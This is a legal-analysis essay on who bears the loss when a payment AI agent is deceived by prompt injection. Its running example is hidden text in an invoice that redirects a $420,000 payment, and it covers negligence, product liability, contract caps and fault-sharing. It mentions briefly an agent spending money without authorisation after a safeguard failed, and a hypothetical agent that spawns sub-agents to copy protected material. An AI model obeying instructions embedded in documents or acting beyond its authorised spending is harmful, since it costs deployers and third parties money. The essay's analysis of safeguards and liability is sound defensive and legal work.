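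Supervision also has limits. Herbosch notes that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that frequent warnings make them less attentive. A manager who approves 300 payments a day is probably not checking them. For an agent that pays within a minute, most useful precautions are set in advance, such as a lower payment limit or a list of permitted accounts that the agent cannot edit.

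The customer could accuse the distributor of giving the agent excessive permissions and of failing to check the new bank details. The criminal's intervention is not a defence to either accusation, because the distributor should have checked new bank details in case an impostor sent them, and limited the agent's spending in case someone tricked it. Careless permissions that played no part in the theft are irrelevant. For example, letting the agent read employees' medical records may have been foolish, but it would not entitle the customer to recover a stolen deposit.

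The distributor's best defence is to show that it took reasonable precautions and the fraudster got past them. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping evidence of access controls, approval steps, tests and the agent's configuration at the time. Proof that other distributors use the same settings offers limited protection, because courts can find a whole industry's practice careless.

### What a careful vendor and developer would have done

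Herbosch says software developers owe two duties in negligence, to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. The software doesn't have to be perfect, because at some point further testing costs more than it saves. A developer also isn't necessarily negligent just because its agent performs worse than a competitor's.

The distributor would argue that the vendor knew of prompt injection, a published weakness, and still connected a model to a payment system with no independent check on the recipient. A claim against the vendor is stronger than one against the developer because the vendor decided what the agent could do and knew it would read and pay strangers' bills. The developer may have supplied the same model to thousands of companies, most of which used it to write or summarise text.

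The developer can also point to its published test results. If a system card reports how often attacks succeed, the vendor had notice and could have designed its product to account for the weakness. But the same document proves that the developer knew about the weakness, and a warning to the vendor may never reach the distributor. Whether the developer should have done more depends partly on how it marketed the model. A developer that advertises a model for unsupervised payments has a much weaker argument that it did not expect the vendor's use.

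A warning has to be specific enough to change what the deployer does. The distributor learns almost nothing from "AI can make mistakes", but from "Text in an invoice can redirect a payment, so restrict the agent to approved accounts" it learns what could happen and how to prevent it. Herbosch thinks a deployer's responsibility grows with what it has been told, which gives developers and vendors a reason to warn clearly. A deployer that understood and accepted the risk may even lose its own claim against the developer, although many states would now only reduce its damages.

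The vendor might argue that using an agent reduces fraud overall because it catches false invoices that tired clerks would pay. Kowert doubts that such arguments persuade juries. General Motors defended where it placed the fuel tanks on its pickup trucks by pointing to the trucks' overall safety, but a jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages. An appeals court overturned that verdict in 1994, so it is weaker evidence for Kowert's view than the size of the award suggests. Even so, a maker cannot explain why it omitted a cheap precaution by pointing to the product's overall benefits.

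Kowert also warns that once an attack is known, an expert can tell the jury with hindsight that a few more lines of code would have stopped it. That is often unfair to a developer, because a few lines of code can't remove a model's susceptibility to injection. The criticism is fairer when a vendor left out a program to compare account numbers.

Vendors and developers can also blame the deployer. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla pointed to the driver's inattention while using its Autopilot system. Herbosch expects such defences to have little effect, because American law can hold someone liable for carelessly enabling another person's carelessness. He adds that such a defence would reward developers for designing systems that make the deployer look negligent, when they should be making systems less likely to cause harm. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky have criticised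 the theory of liability for enabling carelessness, so a defendant would have some academic support.

A later party's carelessness can still relieve an earlier one of liability. In *Braun v. New Hope Township*, which Kowert describes, a farmer broke a "road closed" sign with his tractor. The township put it back at the side of the road instead of in the middle, and a driver crashed a month later. The court held that the township's bad repair relieved the farmer of liability. A developer could make a similar argument if the vendor had discovered the model's weakness, promised to deal with it and installed a filter that did not work. But the developer would have a weaker case than the farmer if it kept supplying the same model and knew the filter was failing.

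### Proving that care would have prevented the loss

Even a clearly careless defendant is not liable if the loss would have happened anyway. Herbosch thinks this is a real difficulty in AI cases, because a well-designed agent, or a human doing the same job, would also make mistakes.

The difficulty depends on what the claimant says the defendant should have done. If the customer says the distributor should have used a clerk, the question is what a clerk would have done. A clerk would probably have missed hidden text and paid the supplier's usual account, which would have prevented the theft. But if the false bank details were printed openly on the invoice, a clerk might well have paid the false account too.

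A claim that the developer should have trained the model better requires comparing probabilities. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster in 40 of 100 replays of the invoice, and a properly tested model would have paid in 10. If better testing never made the model more vulnerable to this invoice, it would have prevented about 30 of the 40 payments, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented the real one. That meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the better model would have paid in 25 replays, the chance falls to 37.5% and the claim fails. In general, the carelessness must have more than doubled the risk.

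Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery even when that chance was below 50%. A court taking that approach here could award the distributor 37.5% of its loss. Herbosch would like courts to extend the approach to AI, but they have mostly confined it to medical cases.

The distributor can avoid these calculations by alleging that a check was missing rather than that the model was weak. A program that blocked payments to unapproved accounts would have stopped this payment however persuasive the invoice was. The missing check is therefore a better basis for a claim, which would usually be against the vendor or the deployer rather than the developer.

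### How generally to describe the risk

Claimants will describe the theft broadly to make the loss look predictable, while defendants will describe it narrowly.

| Description of the risk | Effect on the case |
|---|---|
| Software can go wrong | Makes almost every loss foreseeable, so it limits nothing |
| An outsider may trick the agent into paying the wrong account | Makes this loss foreseeable |
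| An invoice may contain hidden text with new bank details | Makes this loss foreseeable to anyone who follows published attacks |
| This invoice would deceive this model on this day | Makes every loss unforeseeable |

Under Section 34, the right description is the one that explains why the conduct was careless. The distributor should have checked new bank details because someone might supply false ones, and that reason applies whether the fraudster used white text, a forged letter or a telephone call. The second row of the table is therefore about right for the distributor, and also for a vendor that gave an agent access to payments without an independent check.

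*Derdiarian v. Felix*, a New York case that Kowert discusses, shows how little detail a defendant must foresee. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected construction site, throwing a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The danger was that a car would enter the site, whatever the reason. The court held that the contractor did not have to anticipate the "precise manner" of the accident, and left foreseeability to the jury.

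Courts have also changed how they match a harm to a precaution. Under an older approach, which Kowert calls "refocused breach", they ask whether the harm that occurred would have justified the precaution by itself. Under the approach now gaining ground, they ask only whether that harm was among the risks that together justified it. Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details guards against impostors, typing errors and dishonest employees. Under the newer approach, the distributor is liable for omitting the call even if prompt injection was too rare to justify the call by itself.

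In 2017 Kowert rejected an argument that AI would change this reasoning. The argument was that a learning system's experiences after sale could make its conduct so unpredictable that they amounted to a superseding cause, freeing the developer from liability. Kowert predicted that courts would ask whether misuse by third parties was foreseeable and would not require the developer to foresee exactly how the software would respond. Herbosch similarly concludes that only the category of harm must be foreseeable, but allows that this could change if future systems become so general that even the categories are hard to predict.

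Mukherjee and Chang (2026) are more worried. They argue in *Operational Agency* that an agent's autonomy obscures the foreseeability and intent on which existing law depends, and so shields users, deployers and developers from liability. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful instruction and may have had no reason to expect the copying, which is a serious problem for rules that require knowledge or intent. The problem is smaller in the distributor's case, because an outsider set out to make the agent misdirect money and the defendants had been warned that outsiders could do this.

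In his 2024 work on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, as summarised in Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Gabriel Weil wants courts deciding proximate cause to hold a developer liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. That rule would settle the matter in claimants' favour. Abungu broadly agrees but thinks the more urgent problem arises earlier, when a judge decides whether the developer owed a duty at all.

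States differ widely on how foreseeability affects duty. Arizona and Wisconsin don't consider it when deciding duty and leave it for the jury to consider later. Courts in states such as New York examine the particular facts when deciding duty, so a developer can argue that nobody could have predicted the failure and win before a jury hears the case. Abungu proposes that those courts treat harm from an agent's "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" as foreseeable when deciding duty. Juries would then decide carelessness and proximate cause under the existing rules, so a developer could still win.

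Abungu's main reason is that developers chose to build opaque systems because these perform better, and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. The argument has some force, but it assumes that developers could have built a transparent system to do the same job. Abungu mentions decision trees and fixed rules as more transparent alternatives, but neither could read an unfamiliar invoice as a modern agent does. For many products, the real choice was whether to offer an agent at all. A court can more easily criticise a vendor for a smaller choice, such as letting the model make the final decision about where money goes.

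Abungu also limits the proposal to personal injury and expressly excludes purely economic loss, so the distributor could not use it to recover the $420,000. Part of the reasoning could extend to financial loss, since a developer's responsibility for an opaque design does not depend on what the design damages. The rest could not, because it relies on tort law's special concern for people's bodies and minds. The distributor may not need the proposal anyway, because it is meant to help victims of behaviour that looks unforeseeable, and researchers and developers have documented prompt injection for years.

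### What California's AB 316 removes and preserves

California bars one version of the unpredictability argument by statute. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defendants cannot argue that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

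The statute probably bars less than it appears to. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which a defendant had won with the argument the statute forbids. Air Canada tried a version of it and lost. Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, so the Senate amended it in September 2025 to make clear that it would not. Lee and colleagues stress that the statute does not create strict liability, so a claimant must still prove carelessness or another ground for liability.

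If the distributor sued in California, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It would still have stronger arguments for a case about a deceived agent: that the fraudster's crime was a superseding cause, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of attack, or that the distributor had set a reckless spending limit.

The line will be harder to apply to evidence of unpredictable behaviour. A vendor might show that the agent refused the invoice in 99 of 100 replays. The statute allows that evidence on whether the vendor could have foreseen the payment, but jurors might also conclude from it that the agent simply did something strange. A judge may have to tell them to consider it only on foreseeability.

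The statute restricts only defendants, so the distributor cannot blame the agent's autonomy when the customer sues it. If the distributor sues the vendor and the vendor accuses it of carelessness, the distributor is the claimant, and the statute's wording does not stop it from replying that the agent acted unpredictably. But that reply would support the vendor's own argument about foreseeability.

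### Guidance in preparation and English law

The American Law Institute is working on principles for these cases. According to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, its council approved the project in October 2024, and the principles are meant to come from existing tort doctrines. Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale head the list of participants. The project's advisers met on June 26, 2026 to discuss a draft. Courts will not have to follow the principles, but given their basis in existing doctrine, they are unlikely to revive the idea that a foreseeable crime always excuses a careless party.

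English law may be more favorable to developers. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce, a government-backed group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms on July 7, 2026. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose AI models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. That gives developers little protection from liability for prompt injection, because an attack so well documented is hard to call unforeseeable.

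Older cases may give the developer a better defence, since A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects courts to adapt existing doctrines incrementally by analogy. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that people are generally not liable for failing to stop a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing. Lord Goff recognised exceptions, including one for defendants who create a source of danger that strangers may foreseeably set off. A payment agent that obeys text from strangers could be such a danger, although English courts have applied the exception mainly to physical dangers such as fire.

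The Taskforce's views on autonomy also weigh against a complete defence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The statement is not binding, and the Taskforce's summary limits it to "non-deliberate AI harms", so it is unclear how directly it applies to theft. But English judges have relied on an earlier Taskforce statement about cryptoassets, so a developer facing a claim in London would probably cite this one. The distributor would cite *Stansbie*, and the court would have to decide whether the vendor, like the decorator in that case, had promised to keep thieves out.

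## Testing product-defect and contract claims against the developer

The distributor's negligence claim can fail even if it proves that the agent vendor was careless, that an inexpensive check would have stopped the payment, and that the theft was foreseeable. The distributor must also show that the vendor owed it a duty to protect it from this kind of loss, and American courts often find no such duty when the loss is purely financial. Product liability law has much the same limit, and the vendor's contract may restrict any remaining claim.

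### The economic loss rule

The Ninth Circuit's *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2024) is the closest case on stolen money. Michael Terpin, a cryptocurrency investor, told AT&T in 2017 that someone had hijacked his phone number, and he says the company promised him extra security. In 2018 a teenager bribed an employee of an AT&T retailer to move Terpin's number to another phone. The teenager used the number to reset Terpin's passwords, found the credentials for his cryptocurrency in a deleted file, and stole $24 million.

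Terpin's negligence claims failed because of the economic loss rule. In California, the rule bars one party to a contract from suing the other in negligence for lost money unless the duty breached is independent of the contract. AT&T's duty to protect the account came from its customer agreement. Terpin objected that he had no chance to negotiate the agreement, but the court still applied the rule.

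When the case returned to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2025) held that a reasonable jury could find AT&T's failure to be a proximate cause of the theft. AT&T had marked Terpin's file as a fraud risk and had warned customers about this type of scam. But his other claims had already failed for reasons other than causation, so the ruling could help only the one that survived, under a federal statute that protects phone customers' information. The distributor has no obvious equivalent against an AI company.

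*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) gives two reasons for the rule. One is that, between strangers, it prevents a moment's carelessness from creating unlimited liability. The Supreme Court of California's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) concerned a leak that forced about 15,000 people to leave their homes and cost local shops their customers. The shops proposed limiting compensation to businesses within five miles. The court found no good reason to pay a business 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, and rejected all the claims.

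The rule protects the agreement between parties to a contract about who bears which risk. Some courts also apply it to companies linked only by a chain of contracts. In the Seventh Circuit's *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018), hackers stole details of about 2.4 million cards from a grocery chain. The banks that issued the cards sued the grocer, with which they had no direct contract. They lost because they had all joined card networks whose rules already provided some reimbursement. Quoting an earlier case, the court said the issue was duty, not causation.

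The distributor's claim against the vendor resembles Terpin's. Its claim against the developer resembles the banks', because the two are connected through their separate contracts with the vendor. If the stolen money was a customer's deposit, the customer has almost no relationship with either the vendor or the developer. Fear of unlimited liability is a weaker reason to reject the customer's claim, since the theft left one victim with a loss of known size. The developer could reply that one weakness in a popular model might expose thousands of businesses at once. The California court expressly left open how far its concerns apply in cyberspace.

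### Ways around the rule

The distributor would have only a weak argument that its loss was more than purely economic because a thief took its property. The California court defined purely economic loss as financial loss that does not arise from physical, emotional or reputational injury to people or physical injury to property. The fraudster caused no physical damage, and the Ninth Circuit treated even Terpin's stolen cryptocurrency as a monetary loss.

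The choice of state may help more. In *Dittman*, the case about hospital employees' stolen data, Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a negligence claim for purely financial loss because the duty did not come from a contract. In the consumer class action over Target's data breach, which was separate from the banks' claims, the judge considered the economic loss rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not clearly bar the claims. New Jersey can allow a claim by a particularly foreseeable group of victims, though the California court noted that almost no other state has followed New Jersey.

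California has an exception for a "special relationship", which mainly protects people a transaction was meant to benefit. For example, a notary who prepares a will incorrectly can owe money to the person who should have inherited. The distributor could argue that the developer supplied its model to the vendor to benefit businesses like the distributor. That argument is easier to make if the developer helped build a payment agent for distributors than if it sold a general-purpose model.

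Professional malpractice is another exception, so a client can sue a careless accountant for lost money. Musser proposes treating software development as a profession, with a duty owed only to customers in a contractual or nearly contractual relationship with the developer. The proposal would help the distributor sue its vendor, but probably not a model developer it never dealt with.

The rule does not protect a company that commits fraud. But Terpin's claim that AT&T concealed its weaknesses also failed, partly because AT&T had told customers that "no security measures are perfect". An AI company that publishes how often attacks succeed gets similar protection against a claim of concealment.

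In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This would suit a case in which an agent embezzled money or lied to hide a payment. It fits the distributor's case badly because the distributor's agent fell for a fraud rather than committing one.

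### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it and, for some defects, without proving carelessness. It developed around physical goods, so software companies have often argued that they do not sell products.

That argument failed at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked the judge to dismiss the product claim, arguing partly that software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 the judge refused. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product where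 the alleged defect was in its design, but not where it was in the app's ideas or expressions. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

An agent's payment is an action rather than an idea, so that distinction favours a claim over a defect in its payment controls. But the judge decided only whether the case could continue if Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) cite a 2023 California decision that social media platforms are not products, although the judge in that case let negligence claims proceed. A vendor could also argue that an agent it hosts, configures and updates for a monthly fee is a service.

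Google's position in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) is relevant to developers because Google had not sold the app. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that a component's maker can be liable for a finished product if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration created the defect. The judge held that the app's use of technology like Google's published work was not enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs, and the judge held that these allegations were sufficient.

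A developer that sells standard access to one model has usually done much less than that. The judge contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats together with a carmaker. Another court had held that this joint design work was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car. The developer's risk grows if its engineers help the vendor decide how the agent will read invoices and order payments. If they give no such help, the distributor must show that the model itself was defective, which is difficult when every available model can sometimes be tricked.

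### What a safer design would be

American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Under the 1998 *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A court therefore weighs the alternative's benefits against its costs, much as it would in a negligence case. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked adequate guardrails or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions.

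One alternative for a payment agent is to require separate approval when a payee's account details change. The payment program compares each account number with the one in the supplier's file and lets the agent pay if they match. If they differ, the program holds the money and shows an employee both numbers, taking the new one from the payment order rather than the agent's summary. The employee confirms the change with the supplier, using contact details already on file. The distributor receives about 200 such changes a year, so the agent can still pay most bills without help.

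Another alternative is to limit what the agent can do after reading untrusted text. One model, with no access to tools, reads the invoice and may return only certain fields, such as the amount and the account number. A separate program, which follows the distributor's instructions and never treats the invoice's text as commands, determines what to do with those fields. In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a similar system called CaMeL. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A vendor could cite that gap as a drawback of the safer design.

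This separation would stop hidden text from making the agent skip a check, but it would not stop a false account number, because the reading model would copy the number into the right field. A distributor that sues over visible but false bank details therefore needs to base its claim on the missing payee check. That claim points to the vendor rather than the developer, since the developer's model has no list of the distributor's suppliers.

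A developer may also have built a safeguard that failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI's Operator agent spent a user's money without authorisation after a safeguard failed. A claimant in such a case does not have to propose a safer design, because the company had already adopted one.

Herbosch would simplify claims by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Liability for those defects is strict, so the distributor would not need to prove that the developer was careless. The distributor would still need to show what adequate data would have contained and that such data would have prevented this payment.

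Even if the distributor wins on all these points, it may recover nothing. In *East River* (1986), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot use product liability to recover financial losses when a defective product damages only itself. Most states have a similar rule, known as the economic loss rule. Musser notes that courts have let software claims proceed over a burned heart and a child's death, but those were physical injuries, and *Garcia* also concerned a death. In Florida, the distributor might even prefer to call its agent a service, because the state's highest court applies the economic loss rule only in product liability cases.

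### The EU's new directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 removes much of the doubt about whether software is a product by expressly counting it as one. The directive covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new rules.

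The directive deals with security weaknesses much more clearly than American law does. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A manufacturer generally cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own failure to supply necessary security updates. Its liability is also not reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The fraudster's crime would therefore not be a defence, though the injured person's own fault could reduce the award.

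Claimants also get help with evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. No contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability under the directive.

None of this helps the distributor, because only natural persons are entitled to compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded, as is data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself give rise to liability. A company whose agent pays a thief is not a natural person, and its loss is purely economic. An insurer that pays the company is in the same position, because it takes over only the claim the company had.

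A private shopper whose agent pays a fake shop is eligible to claim, but her loss is still purely financial. If hidden text made the agent delete her family photographs, she could have a claim for destroyed data. This distinction could produce odd results with cryptocurrency. She would have an arguable claim if the agent erased the only copy of her access key, but probably none if it sent the coins to a thief, because no data would have been destroyed.

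The distributor would have to rely on national contract law or fault-based liability instead. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

### What the companies' terms say

If the law leaves financial loss to contracts, the distributor's recovery depends on its contract. The table compares the 2025 standard business terms of two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, with those of Salesforce, which sells agents under the name Agentforce. Companies revise such terms often and large customers may negotiate their own, so a claimant needs the version that governed its account at the time of the transfer.

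| Company | Responsibility for results | Usual cap on liability | Main indemnity for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer judges whether outputs suit its use and where it needs human review | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims by outsiders |
| OpenAI | The customer evaluates outputs, with human review where appropriate | Fees paid in the 12 months before the liability arose | Intellectual property claims by outsiders |
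| Salesforce | The customer answers for its users' compliance and its own data | Fees paid for the service concerned in the 12 months before the first incident | Intellectual property claims by outsiders |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability or loss. These indemnities would help if an artist sued the distributor over a picture the model produced, but they do not cover money that an agent sends to a thief. OpenAI's terms have also required business customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims about the applications they build, so a vendor might have to pay for OpenAI's defence if the distributor's customer sued OpenAI over the vendor's agent.

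The cap is usually much smaller than the amount stolen. A distributor that paid $20,000 in annual fees could recover no more than that. Individuals can recover even less. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and a year's payments, and Anthropic's at the greater of $100 and six months' payments, although consumer protection law can override such terms.

All three companies' business terms also exclude indirect or consequential losses. A clause barring consequential losses defeated Terpin's contract claim. California law defines these as secondary losses that depend on the parties' particular circumstances, whereas general damages flow directly and necessarily from the breach. Terpin had bought phone service, so the loss of his cryptocurrency was secondary. The distributor bought software to pay the right suppliers, so it can argue that money sent to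 the wrong account is the most direct loss its contract could produce. If that argument succeeded, the exclusion would not apply, but the cap still would.

The distributor must also show that the vendor broke a promise. Standard terms commonly disclaim implied warranties, and Musser finds that courts routinely enforce such disclaimers. A specific promise, such as "the agent will pay only accounts on the approved list", would help the distributor much more than general language about industry-leading security. Frankfurt Kurnit expects some vendors to make human oversight a condition of the agreement, which could defeat a claim by a distributor that had let its agent make payments without human oversight.

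### Whether contracts should decide

The case for relying on contracts is that they let companies price a risk that varies greatly between customers. The distributor knows how large its invoices are and whether it checks new accounts, while the developer may not know that its model is paying bills. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each use, so that a florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less. Developers who took part would be shielded from tort claims. The essay notes that cloud companies already indemnify customers for some low-risk uses. An article in Lawfare adds that imposing liability too readily could discourage useful products whose developers capture only part of their value.

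These arguments are strongest for a deployer with enough money and expertise to bargain. A large bank can demand a higher liability cap, inspect the vendor's tests and go elsewhere if it dislikes the results. A ten-person distributor simply accepts the vendor's standard terms. It may pay less for its software because of the cap, but it cannot easily tell whether the discount is worth the risk. Some legal systems correct for this. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 can subject a cap in a supplier's standard terms to a test of reasonableness, even when the customer is a business. American courts are more willing to enforce caps between businesses, though generally not in cases of fraud or deliberate harm.

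The customer whose deposit the fraudster stole never agreed to the vendor's terms. A reader of the Hyperdimensional essay objects that the hardest cases involve a careless developer and an injured outsider with no contract between them. The essay itself gives the example of a prompt injection that costs a third party money, and suggests that contracts could provide for compensating such people. But the developer and the business it sells to have little reason to pay for an outsider's protection unless the law requires it. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the contract between those two companies does not bind consumers, but in a state with a strict economic loss rule, consumers may still have no negligence claim.

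The customer can usually sue the distributor under their contract for the return of the deposit. The distributor may then owe the full $420,000, while its own claim against the vendor is capped at a year's fees. This result would be easier to defend if the distributor were the party best able to prevent the theft, but it is best placed only to control its spending limit, not the agent's design. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue favours making companies pay for physical harm from AI regardless of fault, but reaches a different conclusion for financial AI. Logue accepts that even for financial AI, the developer may well be the party that can avoid failures of execution at the lowest cost, but a cap of a year's fees gives the developer little financial reason to do so.

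## Dividing the loss, with a worked example

Suppose the distributor gets past these obstacles and proves that the agent vendor and the developer were both careless. The distributor was careless too, because it let an agent spend up to $500,000 without checking new bank details. A court then has to decide how much of the loss each company bears, given that a stranger's crime also caused it. State rules differ so much that the same conduct could leave an uninsured distributor bearing $126,000 of the $420,000 loss or all of it.

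### When the claimant was careless too

Under comparative fault, a jury, or a judge sitting alone, assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the claimant's award falls by the claimant's own percentage. A claimant with a $100,000 loss and 20% of the fault can recover $80,000. States differ on whether a claimant who bears most of the fault can recover anything. The table is based on Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's chart *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), which the law firm last updated in June 2026.

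| Rule | Where it applies | Award to a claimant 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | Ten states, including California and New York | 40% of the loss |
| No recovery at 50% fault or more | Ten states, including Georgia and Colorado | Nothing |
| No recovery at 51% fault or more | 25 states, including Texas and Illinois | Nothing, except in Michigan |
| No recovery for anything beyond slight negligence | South Dakota | Nothing |
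| No recovery for a claimant with any fault | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia | Nothing |

Michigan is an exception because its bar removes only non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, so a careless claimant there can still recover part of its stolen money. In nearly 40 states, a distributor with 60% of the fault would recover nothing. The chart is only a guide, since some states apply different rules to product liability claims.

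The 50% and 51% bars differ when the claimant is exactly half to blame, as in *Silverlake Park, LLC v. Stewart Title Guaranty Company*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in 2025. A family put more than $13 million into an escrow account, where a neutral company holds money until a deal closes. A family friend and the parties to the deal secretly restructured it and diverted the money. The escrow company had followed their instructions despite warning signs, and the family had sent millions at the friend's request without protecting itself. The judge held the two victims, the family and the escrow company, equally responsible and halved the family's damages. Under Georgia's 50% bar, the family would have recovered nothing.

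### Two businesses deceived by the same emails

The distributor still owes the real supplier. But if the fraudster sent the false invoice from the supplier's hacked mailbox, the distributor could argue that the supplier should bear part of the loss.

The leading case is the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018). Beau Townsend, a car dealer in Ohio, agreed to sell 20 Ford Explorers to Don Hinds, a dealer in Indiana, for about $736,225. A hacker had broken into the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager and set up rules that moved Don Hinds's messages to the deleted items folder and forwarded copies to an outside account. The hacker then passed on only the messages that would not expose the fraud. When Don Hinds offered to pay by check, the hacker replied from the manager's real address that the seller preferred a wire transfer for tax reasons. Don Hinds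 wired the money to a logistics company's account in Texas and collected the cars.

Beau Townsend sued for the price. The trial judge thought both dealers had been negligent, Beau Townsend with its email security and Don Hinds in failing to confirm the payment instructions. He still ordered Don Hinds to pay again, because Beau Townsend had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit reversed and ordered a trial on "whether and to what degree each party is responsible".

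The Sixth Circuit found two possible legal grounds for sharing the loss. One was the law on forged checks, under which someone can bear a loss to which their carelessness substantially contributed. The other was agency law, under which a business can be responsible for an impostor it carelessly allowed to look genuine. In an Ohio case from 1945, a company closed its parking lot for the day but failed to secure it. A teenager posed as the attendant, took a regular customer's keys and crashed her car. The court in that case held that the company could be liable if the customer had reasonably believed he worked there. Later Ohio cases have not applied that rule consistently, so the Sixth Circuit was unsure whether it still covered a case like this.

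*Beau Townsend* also leaves unclear how a trial court should divide the loss. The opinion refers to apportioning it by comparative fault, but also to finding which party "was in the best position to prevent the fraud". Comparative fault can divide a loss 70–30, while the second test tends to put all of it on one party.

In both of the email fraud cases the Sixth Circuit relied on, one party bore the whole loss. In *Arrow Truck Sales*, a buyer lost $570,000 because it hadn't called the seller about new bank details that conflicted with the old ones. The judge found that neither side had been negligent in maintaining its email, so a company can bear a loss like this even if its computer security was adequate. In *Bile v. RREMC*, a claimant lost a $63,000 settlement because his lawyer knew of an attempt to divert the money and didn't warn the other side, which then paid the thief.

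In April 2026, an Ohio appeals court also put the whole loss on one party, a railroad contractor. According to Abshier, a lawyer at the firm Reminger, the contractor had wired about $44,000 to an impostor. The trial judge ruled for the contractor because the emails seemed to come from the supplier's account. The appeals court reversed because the new bank account was in New Mexico, the supplier was in Maryland, and the contractor had never dealt with the payee in nearly two decades of business. The court did not decide whether Ohio should adopt the "best position" rule, because neither side had challenged it.

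California's approach allows more sharing of the loss. Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2025) discusses *Thomas v. Corbyn*, in which defendants sent a $475,000 settlement to a fraudster. The court applied a rule that shifts a loss to a careless party to the extent that its carelessness contributed to the loss. The defendants still bore the full loss because the person they owed was not at fault.

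These decisions would make it hard for the distributor to shift much of the loss to its supplier. The false invoice named an account the supplier had never used, which is the warning sign courts have emphasised most. If a court still held the supplier 25% responsible for the loss because its mailbox had been hacked, the distributor's $420,000 loss would fall by $105,000. If the fraudster had only imitated the supplier's email address, a court would have little reason to blame the supplier.

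Businesses can also agree on a division without going to court. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co.* (2018), the deceived manufacturer paid its real supplier about half of the debt and made the other half depend on its insurance claim. This gave the supplier a reason to help prove the claim.

### Whether anyone else pays the fraudster's share

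The fraudster is more to blame than any of the companies but is unlikely to pay. State law determines whether the fraudster's share of the loss falls on the distributor or on the companies it sues.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant that helped cause the harm can owe all the damages, however small its own fault, as Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually seek contribution from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the claimant bears the shortfall if one cannot pay. Many states combine the two systems.

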